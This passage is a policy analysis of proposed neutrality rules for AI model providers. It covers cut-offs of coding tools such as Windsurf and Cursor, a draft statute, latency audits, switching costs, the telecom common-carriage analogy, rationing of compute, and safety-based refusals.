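Leaving out a market-power test has some merit. OpenAI had half of this market at the end of 2023, but a regulator that took two years to prove that OpenAI was dominant would have finished just as Anthropic overtook it. Ramzanali and Rajan warn of "serial monopoly", in which each company leads for only months but can do lasting damage to application developers in that time. A revenue threshold would have met this concern without covering every company.

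### How the draft would apply

Ramzanali and Rajan write that their rule would have prevented the Windsurf cut-off. They are probably right if Anthropic's only reason was OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf. Windsurf was buying the same models as Cursor for the same purpose, and the draft contains no exception for a customer with ties to a competitor. But Anthropic could answer that a company about to join OpenAI is not in the same position as Cursor, because OpenAI might learn from Claude's outputs.

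The shortage of computing power makes the case harder to decide. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company was saving capacity for "sustainable partnerships". If the favoured customers had a "partnership" with Anthropic in the draft's sense, the draft would prohibit giving them priority, whatever the reason. If they were ordinary customers, Anthropic would only have to show that it had rationed capacity reasonably. Windsurf was without direct access for about six weeks, so a ruling would have come too late to help unless there was an emergency procedure. The draft provides none because it leaves enforcement to be written later.

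Whether a provider could sell a faster tier is an easier question. The statutory text does not mention tiers, but Ramzanali and Rajan say that providers could sell them, and Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* adds that a provider could not discriminate among customers within a tier. This follows the telephone law, not the 2015 net neutrality rules. It is less clear what a provider could do when capacity runs short. A provider that served the fast tier first would be honouring a contract open to anyone, but if its affiliates had bought that tier, it would also be favouring them in allocating a scarce resource, which the draft forbids without exception.

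The text is least clear about whether a provider must give a rival laboratory access. It doesn't list being a competitor as a ground for refusal, which favours the laboratory. But a company that wants to train a competing model on Claude's answers is using the service differently from one that wants to summarise contracts, and a court could well treat the two as differently situated. Anthropic could also argue that it treats everyone alike because its ban on building competing products appears in every customer's terms. But a neutrality rule should catch a clause that binds everyone and hurts only competitors. The draft should have specified which uses a provider may forbid, which could plausibly include training a rival model on the outputs but not building a competing application.

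A regulator judging OpenAI's refusal to supply Cursor would have to decide whether an owner's record counts against a business it has just bought. A supplier may reasonably avoid a customer that has broken its contracts, but the alleged breaches here were by other companies with the same owner.

### Neutral Inference

Gaston Besanson and Marcelo Celani, of Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires, argue in *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) that a provider that wants to hurt a rival will seldom refuse service openly. It is more likely to answer the rival's requests a little more slowly, reject more of them, or hold back features, all of which are hard for outsiders to see. Besanson and Celani draw on the economic theory of raising rivals' costs, in which a company gains by making its competitors' products worse or more expensive and then picking up the customers they lose. Weakening rivals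 may even be more profitable than excluding them, because their products still make the platform more attractive.

Their proposal, Neutral Inference, is named after the running of a trained model to answer requests. Unlike the draft statute, it covers a service only when three conditions hold together:

1. Applications rely on the service, and replacing it would mean substantial re-engineering or a measurable loss of quality, cost or legal compliance.
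2. The company that controls the service also sells products that compete with those of its API customers.
3. The company can make rivals' service worse without changing its posted prices.

A company that met all three would have three duties. It could not give its own products materially better quality of service than it gave similar outside customers, after allowing for real differences in cost and risk. It would have to keep records of routing, which is how a model chooses among outside tools and services for a task. If a user asked an assistant to book a flight, for example, the record would list the eligible booking services, the one the model chose and any commercial deal that influenced the choice. The company would also have to offer similar buyers non-discriminatory terms, with a fast way to settle disputes.

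The audit for the first duty compares the service a provider gives its own products with the service it gives outside customers in the same region, on the same tier and making the same kinds of request. Besanson and Celani suggest, as an illustration, flagging any gap above 15 percent that persists over a rolling seven-day window without a documented objective reason. They would apply this test to rejected requests and to the slowest responses, since an average can hide the delays that users notice.

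Suppose a provider's coding tool has a 95th-percentile response time of 2.0 seconds, meaning that 95 percent of its requests finish within that time. For a rival's tool using the same model, the figure is 2.5 seconds. The auditor flags the 25 percent gap.

The provider then explains that its tool runs in the same building as the model, which saves 0.3 seconds on every request. Besanson and Celani accept such co-location as a legitimate efficiency. Without it, the provider's tool would take 2.3 seconds. That leaves an unexplained gap of 0.2 seconds, or about 9 percent, so the provider passes.

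The result depends almost entirely on the 0.3-second credit. Any credit above about 0.17 seconds brings the gap under the threshold, and the provider knows far more than the auditor about how much time its own buildings and cables save. The provider may also be choosing to keep part of that advantage, if it could house a rival's servers in the same building and declines to. A careful provider could slow a rival by 14 percent indefinitely without triggering an alarm. The test would catch crude discrimination, but an auditor would need access to the provider's internal measurements to catch much else.

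So far, the known cases do not fit the prediction of hidden harm very well. Anthropic and OpenAI announced or openly defended their refusals, so nobody needed a latency audit to find them. The closest match is Windsurf's lack of direct access to Claude 4 at launch, when competing tools seemed to have it, according to The American Bazaar. Hidden discrimination would be harder to detect, which is the best argument for audits.

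### Routes to a binding rule

Ramzanali and Rajan prefer an act of Congress because it would cover the whole industry at once. Congress has already considered a broader measure, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. This Senate bill from the 2021–22 session would have banned self-preferencing by large platforms that the FTC and the Justice Department had jointly designated. Ramzanali and Rajan think it would probably have covered AI models, but it never became law, and Brookings considered a similar law unlikely in the political climate of March 2026. In May 2026, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, were still urging Congress and state legislatures to adopt neutrality rules for models.

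States could act alone, as California did on net neutrality, but they would probably face similar lawsuits and funding conditions.

The FTC could try to write a rule under its existing power over unfair methods of competition. Ramzanali and Rajan expect such a rule to lead to litigation, and suggest that Congress remove the doubt by declaring API discrimination unfair competition.

An excluded customer could also bring an antitrust suit, but *Trinko* (2004) makes such a suit hard to win. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 had required Verizon to share its local network with competitors. A law firm that bought service from one of them sued, alleging that Verizon filled competitors' orders badly to keep customers for itself. The Supreme Court held that the alleged conduct did not violate antitrust law, which generally lets even a monopolist choose whom to deal with.

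Windsurf would have come closer than the law firm to meeting the refusal-to-deal test from *FTC v. Facebook*, because Anthropic had voluntarily sold to Windsurf, kept selling to others, and turned down Windsurf's money. But Windsurf would first have had to prove that Anthropic had monopoly power, and a market share of 40 percent is below what American courts usually require. The shortage of computing power would also have given Anthropic a legitimate reason to refuse, and even a win for Windsurf would have bound only Anthropic.

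Providers could also adopt neutrality principles voluntarily, though their current terms run counter to such principles. Ramzanali and Rajan doubt that providers would do so without political pressure, and note that self-regulation is often poor at uncovering violations.

The European Union already has much of the necessary law. Its Digital Markets Act restricts self-preferencing, tying and discriminatory access by companies the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers. Ramzanali and Wheeler argue that these rules fit the conduct of model providers well, but they report that the Commission decided in 2026 not to extend the Act to generative AI services. The EU's cloud-switching rules do not solve the problem because, as Constantin points out, they protect customers who leave a provider, whereas in Cursor's case the provider was withdrawing.

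## How far the telecom analogy holds for AI

For much of the twentieth century, most Americans could buy telephone service from only one company, whereas a developer who loses access to one AI model can switch to another. Critics of neutrality rules see this as a reason not to impose them on model providers. They also doubt that regulators could apply a telephone-era duty to a product that changes every few months.

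### Switching to another model

The lead in this market can change quickly. Menlo Ventures estimates that OpenAI's share of spending on model APIs fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's reached 40 percent. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so its ranking calls for some caution, but Korinek and Vipra (2024) noticed the same instability. They had described OpenAI's GPT-4 as well ahead of every other model in September 2023, but a year later they found the market in flux.

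Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that deals between cloud companies and AI developers have helped keep the market open. The cloud companies supply money and computing power, and the developers supply expertise. Most developers deal with several cloud companies, so no single partner can easily shut out the rest. Barnett also argues that the money lets independent developers enter a market they could not otherwise afford to enter. He compares regulators who want to act now to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed.

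Anthropic's ownership fits this account. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all invested in the company by January 2026, according to Ramzanali and Rajan. But Barnett's argument is mainly about whether a cloud company can use its partnerships to dominate AI. It is much less relevant to whether Anthropic can shut out a company like Windsurf, which bought access to Anthropic's models and competed with its coding tool.

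Barnett also argues that leaders in digital markets tend to fall suddenly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone appeared in 2007. The examples only partly support this. Barnett notes that the share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71 percent in 2014–15 to 32 percent in 2022, but the same surveys show Instagram, which has the same owner, rising from 52 to 62 percent. Nokia and BlackBerry lost to Apple and Google, which became gatekeepers for phone applications. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, cite a count of 209 platforms that failed over twenty years, most of them after about five years, and contrast these with the five largest technology companies, which have held their main markets for far longer.

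How much losing access to a model matters to a developer depends on whether another model will do. In March 2026 Brookings judged that the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were about equally good for coding, so one company's refusal to serve a developer might not be effective. Many business customers already buy from several providers because they remember being locked in by earlier technologies, according to *Contested Ground* (2025), a consultancy's paper. Cursor's experience also supports the critics, since OpenAI's models handled only a small share of its traffic.

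Switching is harder for customers who have built more around one model. Fideres' *The AI boom is following a familiar script* warns that switching costs rise as a business designs its workflows and agents for a particular provider. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) describes a "context flywheel" in which an application stores its users' conversations, files and projects and uses them to give better answers, which attracts more users. Users who leave would lose that stored record.

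Windsurf could send requests elsewhere at once because it already offered several companies' models. But some of its users wanted Claude and could get it from a competitor, and some of them left. A developer that is cut off from a model can lose customers even if it has a good substitute, when its rivals still offer the model those customers prefer.

Brookings adds that all three leading providers have exclusionary terms and might enforce them together. The threat is smaller than this suggests, because only Anthropic's terms clearly cover competing applications. A coding tool excluded by Anthropic could use Google's or OpenAI's models without breaking their terms, although OpenAI's treatment of Cursor shows that a provider can refuse on other grounds.

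Ramzanali and Rajan's warning about "serial monopoly" is an answer to the critics, since even a brief lead can do lasting damage. Suppose a coding tool without the best model loses 5 percent of its users each month to rivals that have it. After four months it has lost about 19 percent. Another company may then release a better model and sell it to everyone, but by then the lost users have stored their projects with the rivals. Ramzanali and Rajan also doubt that the leader will keep changing if models become better than people at improving models, since the leader at that point might stay ahead.

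Developers can also escape a provider's control by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Brookings expects cheap Chinese models to let developers get around any blockade by American providers. It quotes Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, who says there is an "80% chance" that a startup seeking the firm's support uses one. Developers inside large companies, however, rarely used them in March 2026.

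The case for a neutrality rule would become stronger if governments restricted Chinese models on security grounds. If Congress barred them from federal contract work, for instance, a government contractor that lost access to Claude would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

Most developers can avoid ruin by switching providers, but they can still fall behind competitors while they adjust. Much of that harm depends on how much notice the provider gives. Windsurf had five days and Cursor had about eleven weeks. The draft statute does not include a compulsory notice period, which would be a much smaller intervention than a general duty of equal treatment and would help even where a provider had a good reason to stop selling.

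### A product that keeps changing

Yoo (2018), in *Common Carriage's Domain*, uses the history of regulated industries to identify five conditions under which common carriage is most likely to work:

1. The product is a commodity, with little difference between one unit and another.
2. It connects to related products through simple interfaces.
3. The transmission technology is uniform and stable.
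4. The network is fully built.
5. Demand for each company's product is fairly stable.

Water, gas and electricity have long operated successfully under such rules. Yoo considers broadband a poor fit, largely because of the first condition. To enforce equal treatment, a regulator must decide whether two customers bought the same thing. This was fairly easy when people used the internet for email and web pages, whose performance depended only on when the last packet arrived. Video and calls also depend on delay, how regularly packets arrive and how many get lost, so two connections with the same bandwidth may be different products.

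AI models can differ in more ways than this, including accuracy, speed, the amount of text they can handle and the requests they refuse. But a neutrality rule concerns how a provider treats its own customers, so a regulator would not have to decide whether Claude is worth more than Gemini. Two small companies that request the same version of Claude on the same tier are buying nearly the same product.

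Large customers are harder to compare. Yoo cites telephone cases in which courts treated services negotiated for a large customer's particular needs as different products. Windsurf's default model was its own adapted version of Claude, and an agreement covering such a model could easily count as a separate product. The duty would therefore work best for small customers on standard terms, whom a provider has little reason to exclude, and less well for large, successful customers that compete with the provider's own applications.

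AI models meet Yoo's second condition reasonably well. Most customers reach them through an API, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which Moure and colleagues cite as an example of an open protocol, offers a shared way to connect models to outside data and tools. Models plainly do not meet the other three conditions. The leading companies replace their models every few months. Their suppliers are still building rapidly. Brookings cites a Bloomberg estimate that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon will make $610 billion in capital investments in 2026, about three times what they spent in 2024. OpenAI's market share fell by almost half between 2023 and 2025.

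These failures are a stronger argument against price regulation than against equal treatment rules. A regulator setting a model's price would have to estimate its costs and future demand, and would often finish after a better model had replaced it. A rule that a provider must offer each new version to similar customers at the same time requires no such estimates.

Critics also can't consistently argue both that customers can switch models easily and that models differ in ways that make a neutrality rule hard to apply. Brookings quotes analyst Mary Meeker and the chief executive of Intuit, who both see models becoming commodities. If they are right, customers have less need for a neutrality rule because they can switch easily, but Yoo's first condition is met and the rule would be simple to apply. If models differ in important ways, the rule is harder to apply, but losing access to one does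 more damage.

Yoo's other main criticism is that requiring equal treatment without regulating prices cannot stop an integrated company from excluding rivals, because the company can charge everyone the same high price and lose nothing on what its own application pays, as the railroads that owned coal mines could. Wheeler repeatedly said that the FCC's 2015 rules did not regulate rates, but he later told a Senate committee that removing the FCC's power to review rates after a complaint would "gut" the rules.

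The draft AI statute has this weakness because it doesn't limit prices. Narechania and Sitaraman see the same problem and propose separating the businesses, while Yoo cites research finding that integration is usually efficient and good for consumers. For now, competition between providers partly limits prices. If Anthropic charged every coding tool too much, the tools could move to OpenAI or Google. An equal-treatment rule on its own is therefore safest while several good models are on sale, but it would need price regulation too if only one remained.

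### What makes a business a common carrier

Calling model providers common carriers would not settle the matter, because nobody has found a reliable test for who belongs in the category. Yoo reviews the proposed tests. In 1934 the Supreme Court abandoned the test of whether a business was "affected with a public interest." A monopoly test does not explain why taxis and inns had to serve everyone. Under a third test, common carriers are companies that offer their service to the public without distinction, but a company can deliberately avoid that status by reserving the right to refuse service. The leading model providers all reserve this right in their terms.

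Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, goes further and argues that there is no coherent law of common carriage. The rules for telephones, cable television and broadcasting arose in different circumstances, and courts treated them differently. Reid would separate three issues that the term "common carriage" combines: which companies a rule covers, what it requires of them, and whether the First Amendment allows it.

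Reid was writing about social media. Texas and Florida had restricted the removal of users' posts, and legislators defended such laws as common carriage rules, hoping to avoid First Amendment objections. The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law, while the Eleventh Circuit held that social media companies exercise editorial judgment and "aren't common carriers". In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court vacated both decisions and sent the cases back, but indicated that a company's selection of posts for a feed can be protected expression.

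A model provider could try a similar argument, since it decides what its model will and will not write. The argument is weaker here because the draft statute does not dictate what a model may write, and a provider could apply the same content rules to every customer. The provider would have a better claim if the rule forced it to help a customer spread a message it objects to, but none of the known cut-offs involved such a dispute.

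Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, accepts that there was never a checklist for deciding which businesses to regulate. Lawmakers reasoned by analogy, and the businesses they chose had a family resemblance. Most provided services that other activities depended on, and their competition could be limited by the cost of building a second network, the value of joining the network everyone else used, or the difficulty of switching. At various times, the regulated businesses included grain elevators, insurers and blacksmiths who shod horses.

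AI models share several of these features. They are a service that thousands of other products use as an input, and three companies sell most of it. Other features are missing or weak. Railroads have to connect with each other to carry goods across the country, but Claude can answer a question without connecting to Gemini.

AI does not have to match the telephone network exactly to be regulated like a utility, since grain elevators did not match it either. But such comparisons are less useful for deciding whether and how to regulate AI. A test loose enough to include blacksmiths could also include accounting software, and a resemblance to railroads does not show whether AI companies should face equal-treatment rules, price controls or separation. Sitaraman says that public utility regulation never followed a single blueprint, and Reid also wants regulators to consider each kind of company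 in its own context. They disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both would base the case for a rule on evidence about the industry it would govern.

### Rationing scarce computing power

Broadband rules also had to deal with shortages. The FCC's 2015 bans on blocking and throttling had an exception for "reasonable network management". A provider could slow traffic to relieve congestion, for instance, if its reason was mainly technical rather than commercial. The ban on paid priority had no such exception. For other practices, the FCC would consider factors including the effect on competition and whether the practice treated all applications alike.

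Network congestion often passes within hours, and a provider can respond by slowing everyone on the affected line a little. But a shortage of AI chips can last for months, and the supplier decides well in advance who will get the chips. Some of the companies making these decisions also develop AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *Competition in Generative AI* warns that the largest cloud companies have privileged access to limited hardware, which gives their own models an advantage.

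The draft statute treats shortages much as the FCC treated paid priority. It bans providers from favouring their affiliates, even for a good reason, but lets them ration among other customers in any reasonable way.

Suppose a provider can serve 100 units of demand and receives orders for 120: 40 for its own application, 30 from a company it has invested in, and 30 and 20 from two independent rivals. The provider fills the first two orders completely and divides the remaining 30 units between the rivals, who receive 60 percent of their orders. If it had cut every order by the same proportion, each customer would have received about 83 percent.

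The gap between 100 and 60 percent would give a regulator reason to suspect favouritism but would not prove it. The provider might explain that its own application and its affiliate had reserved capacity a year earlier and paid in advance. The regulator would then need to know whether the provider had offered rivals the same terms. If rivals had declined the offer to save money, the provider was only keeping its contracts, but if it never made the offer, the reservations were themselves a form of favouritism. However, the provider might break the law in either case, because the draft's ban on favouring affiliates does not mention prior contracts.

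Equal cuts are not always the fairest way to handle a shortage. Customers who expect them will order more than they need, and basing each share on past use would hold back a fast-growing startup. So a regulator could reasonably accept several methods, provided the company had published its choice beforehand and applied it to its own products. The draft already requires providers to publish their policies on priority, which would help a regulator spot a method chosen after the shortage began.

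Records of what the provider did next would also help. If a provider cuts off a paying customer, citing a lack of capacity, and then signs up new customers of the same size, the shortage was probably not the real reason. Anthropic quickly resumed supplying Windsurf under a new owner, which is evidence of this sort, although Anthropic was also adding capacity.

A provider could still get around the draft by moving chips from serving customers to training its next model, which would hurt all its customers without favouring any of them. The draft would probably allow this, and a regulator could hardly forbid it, since companies have to train new models somehow. Scarcity makes a neutrality rule harder to enforce, but it also gives providers a plausible excuse for refusing rivals, so an exemption for shortages would remove the rule when customers need it most.

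### Refusing customers for safety

A telephone company could carry a criminal's call without making the criminal any more capable, but an AI model might make the criminal more capable. Stucke and Ezrachi note fears that terrorists without specialist training could use these models to develop biological weapons or carry out powerful cyberattacks. Providers therefore need some freedom to turn customers away. The draft statute's exception for misuse, as worded, does not give them that freedom, so they would have to rely on the general rule, which forbids only unreasonable discrimination.

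Identity checks should easily satisfy a neutrality rule. A provider that asks every customer for proof of identity treats them all alike, and a customer who refuses is in a different position from one who agrees. Stricter checks for customers who want help with virology, for example, would also be reasonable if they applied to everyone doing similar work.

Bans for misuse raise problems of proof. Since 2024, OpenAI has reported banning accounts behind covert influence campaigns, including Russian and Iranian ones. Suppose the people behind such a campaign set up a research centre in another country as a front, and the centre bought API access, was banned and complained under the draft statute. The draft lets providers refuse companies controlled by foreign adversaries, a term that covers Russia and Iran, but OpenAI would have to show who controlled the centre. It could not use that exception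 against an ordinary domestic fraudster.

OpenAI would probably win both cases, because a customer that runs a deception is not similarly situated to one that does not. But if regulators followed telephone law, the provider would have to justify the different treatment, and its evidence might reveal how it detects abuse. A better exception would let a provider suspend a customer immediately on reasonable suspicion and explain the suspension to a regulator afterwards, in confidence.

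The hardest case is a provider that releases a powerful model only to users it has vetted. The draft lists "version availability" among the practices it covers, so withholding a model from some customers could count as discrimination. If a new model is unusually good at finding security flaws, the risk is a reasonable basis for offering it only to companies that defend important computer systems. The restriction becomes suspect if the provider also puts the model into its own coding tool, sells that tool to the public and tells rival toolmakers that the model is too dangerous for them. The provider might reply that it can monitor its own product more closely. A regulator should then ask whether a rival that accepted the same monitoring could have the model too.

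Telephone history shows that safety can serve as a pretext. AT&T long banned customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its lines, arguing that the equipment might harm the network. The ban even covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. The FCC upheld the ban on the device, but a court overturned that decision in 1956. In the *Carterfone* decision of 1968, the FCC struck down AT&T's general ban on outside devices. AT&T then required customers to connect such devices through protective equipment that it supplied. In the 1970s the FCC replaced that requirement with technical standards, and customers could connect any equipment that met them.

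In the main cases where AI providers cut off customers in 2025 and 2026, they cited competition, scarce capacity, breaches of contract and distrust of a new owner, but not danger to the public. A neutrality law could lead providers to cite safety more often by making it one of the few acceptable reasons for refusing a rival. Public standards like those the FCC wrote for telephone equipment would make safety claims easier to check, but they are much harder to write for AI. Engineers could measure whether a device sent too much voltage down a telephone line, but no comparable measurement shows whether a customer will misuse a model. A regulator would therefore often have to judge the provider's reasons and compare the restrictions on its rivals with those on its own products.
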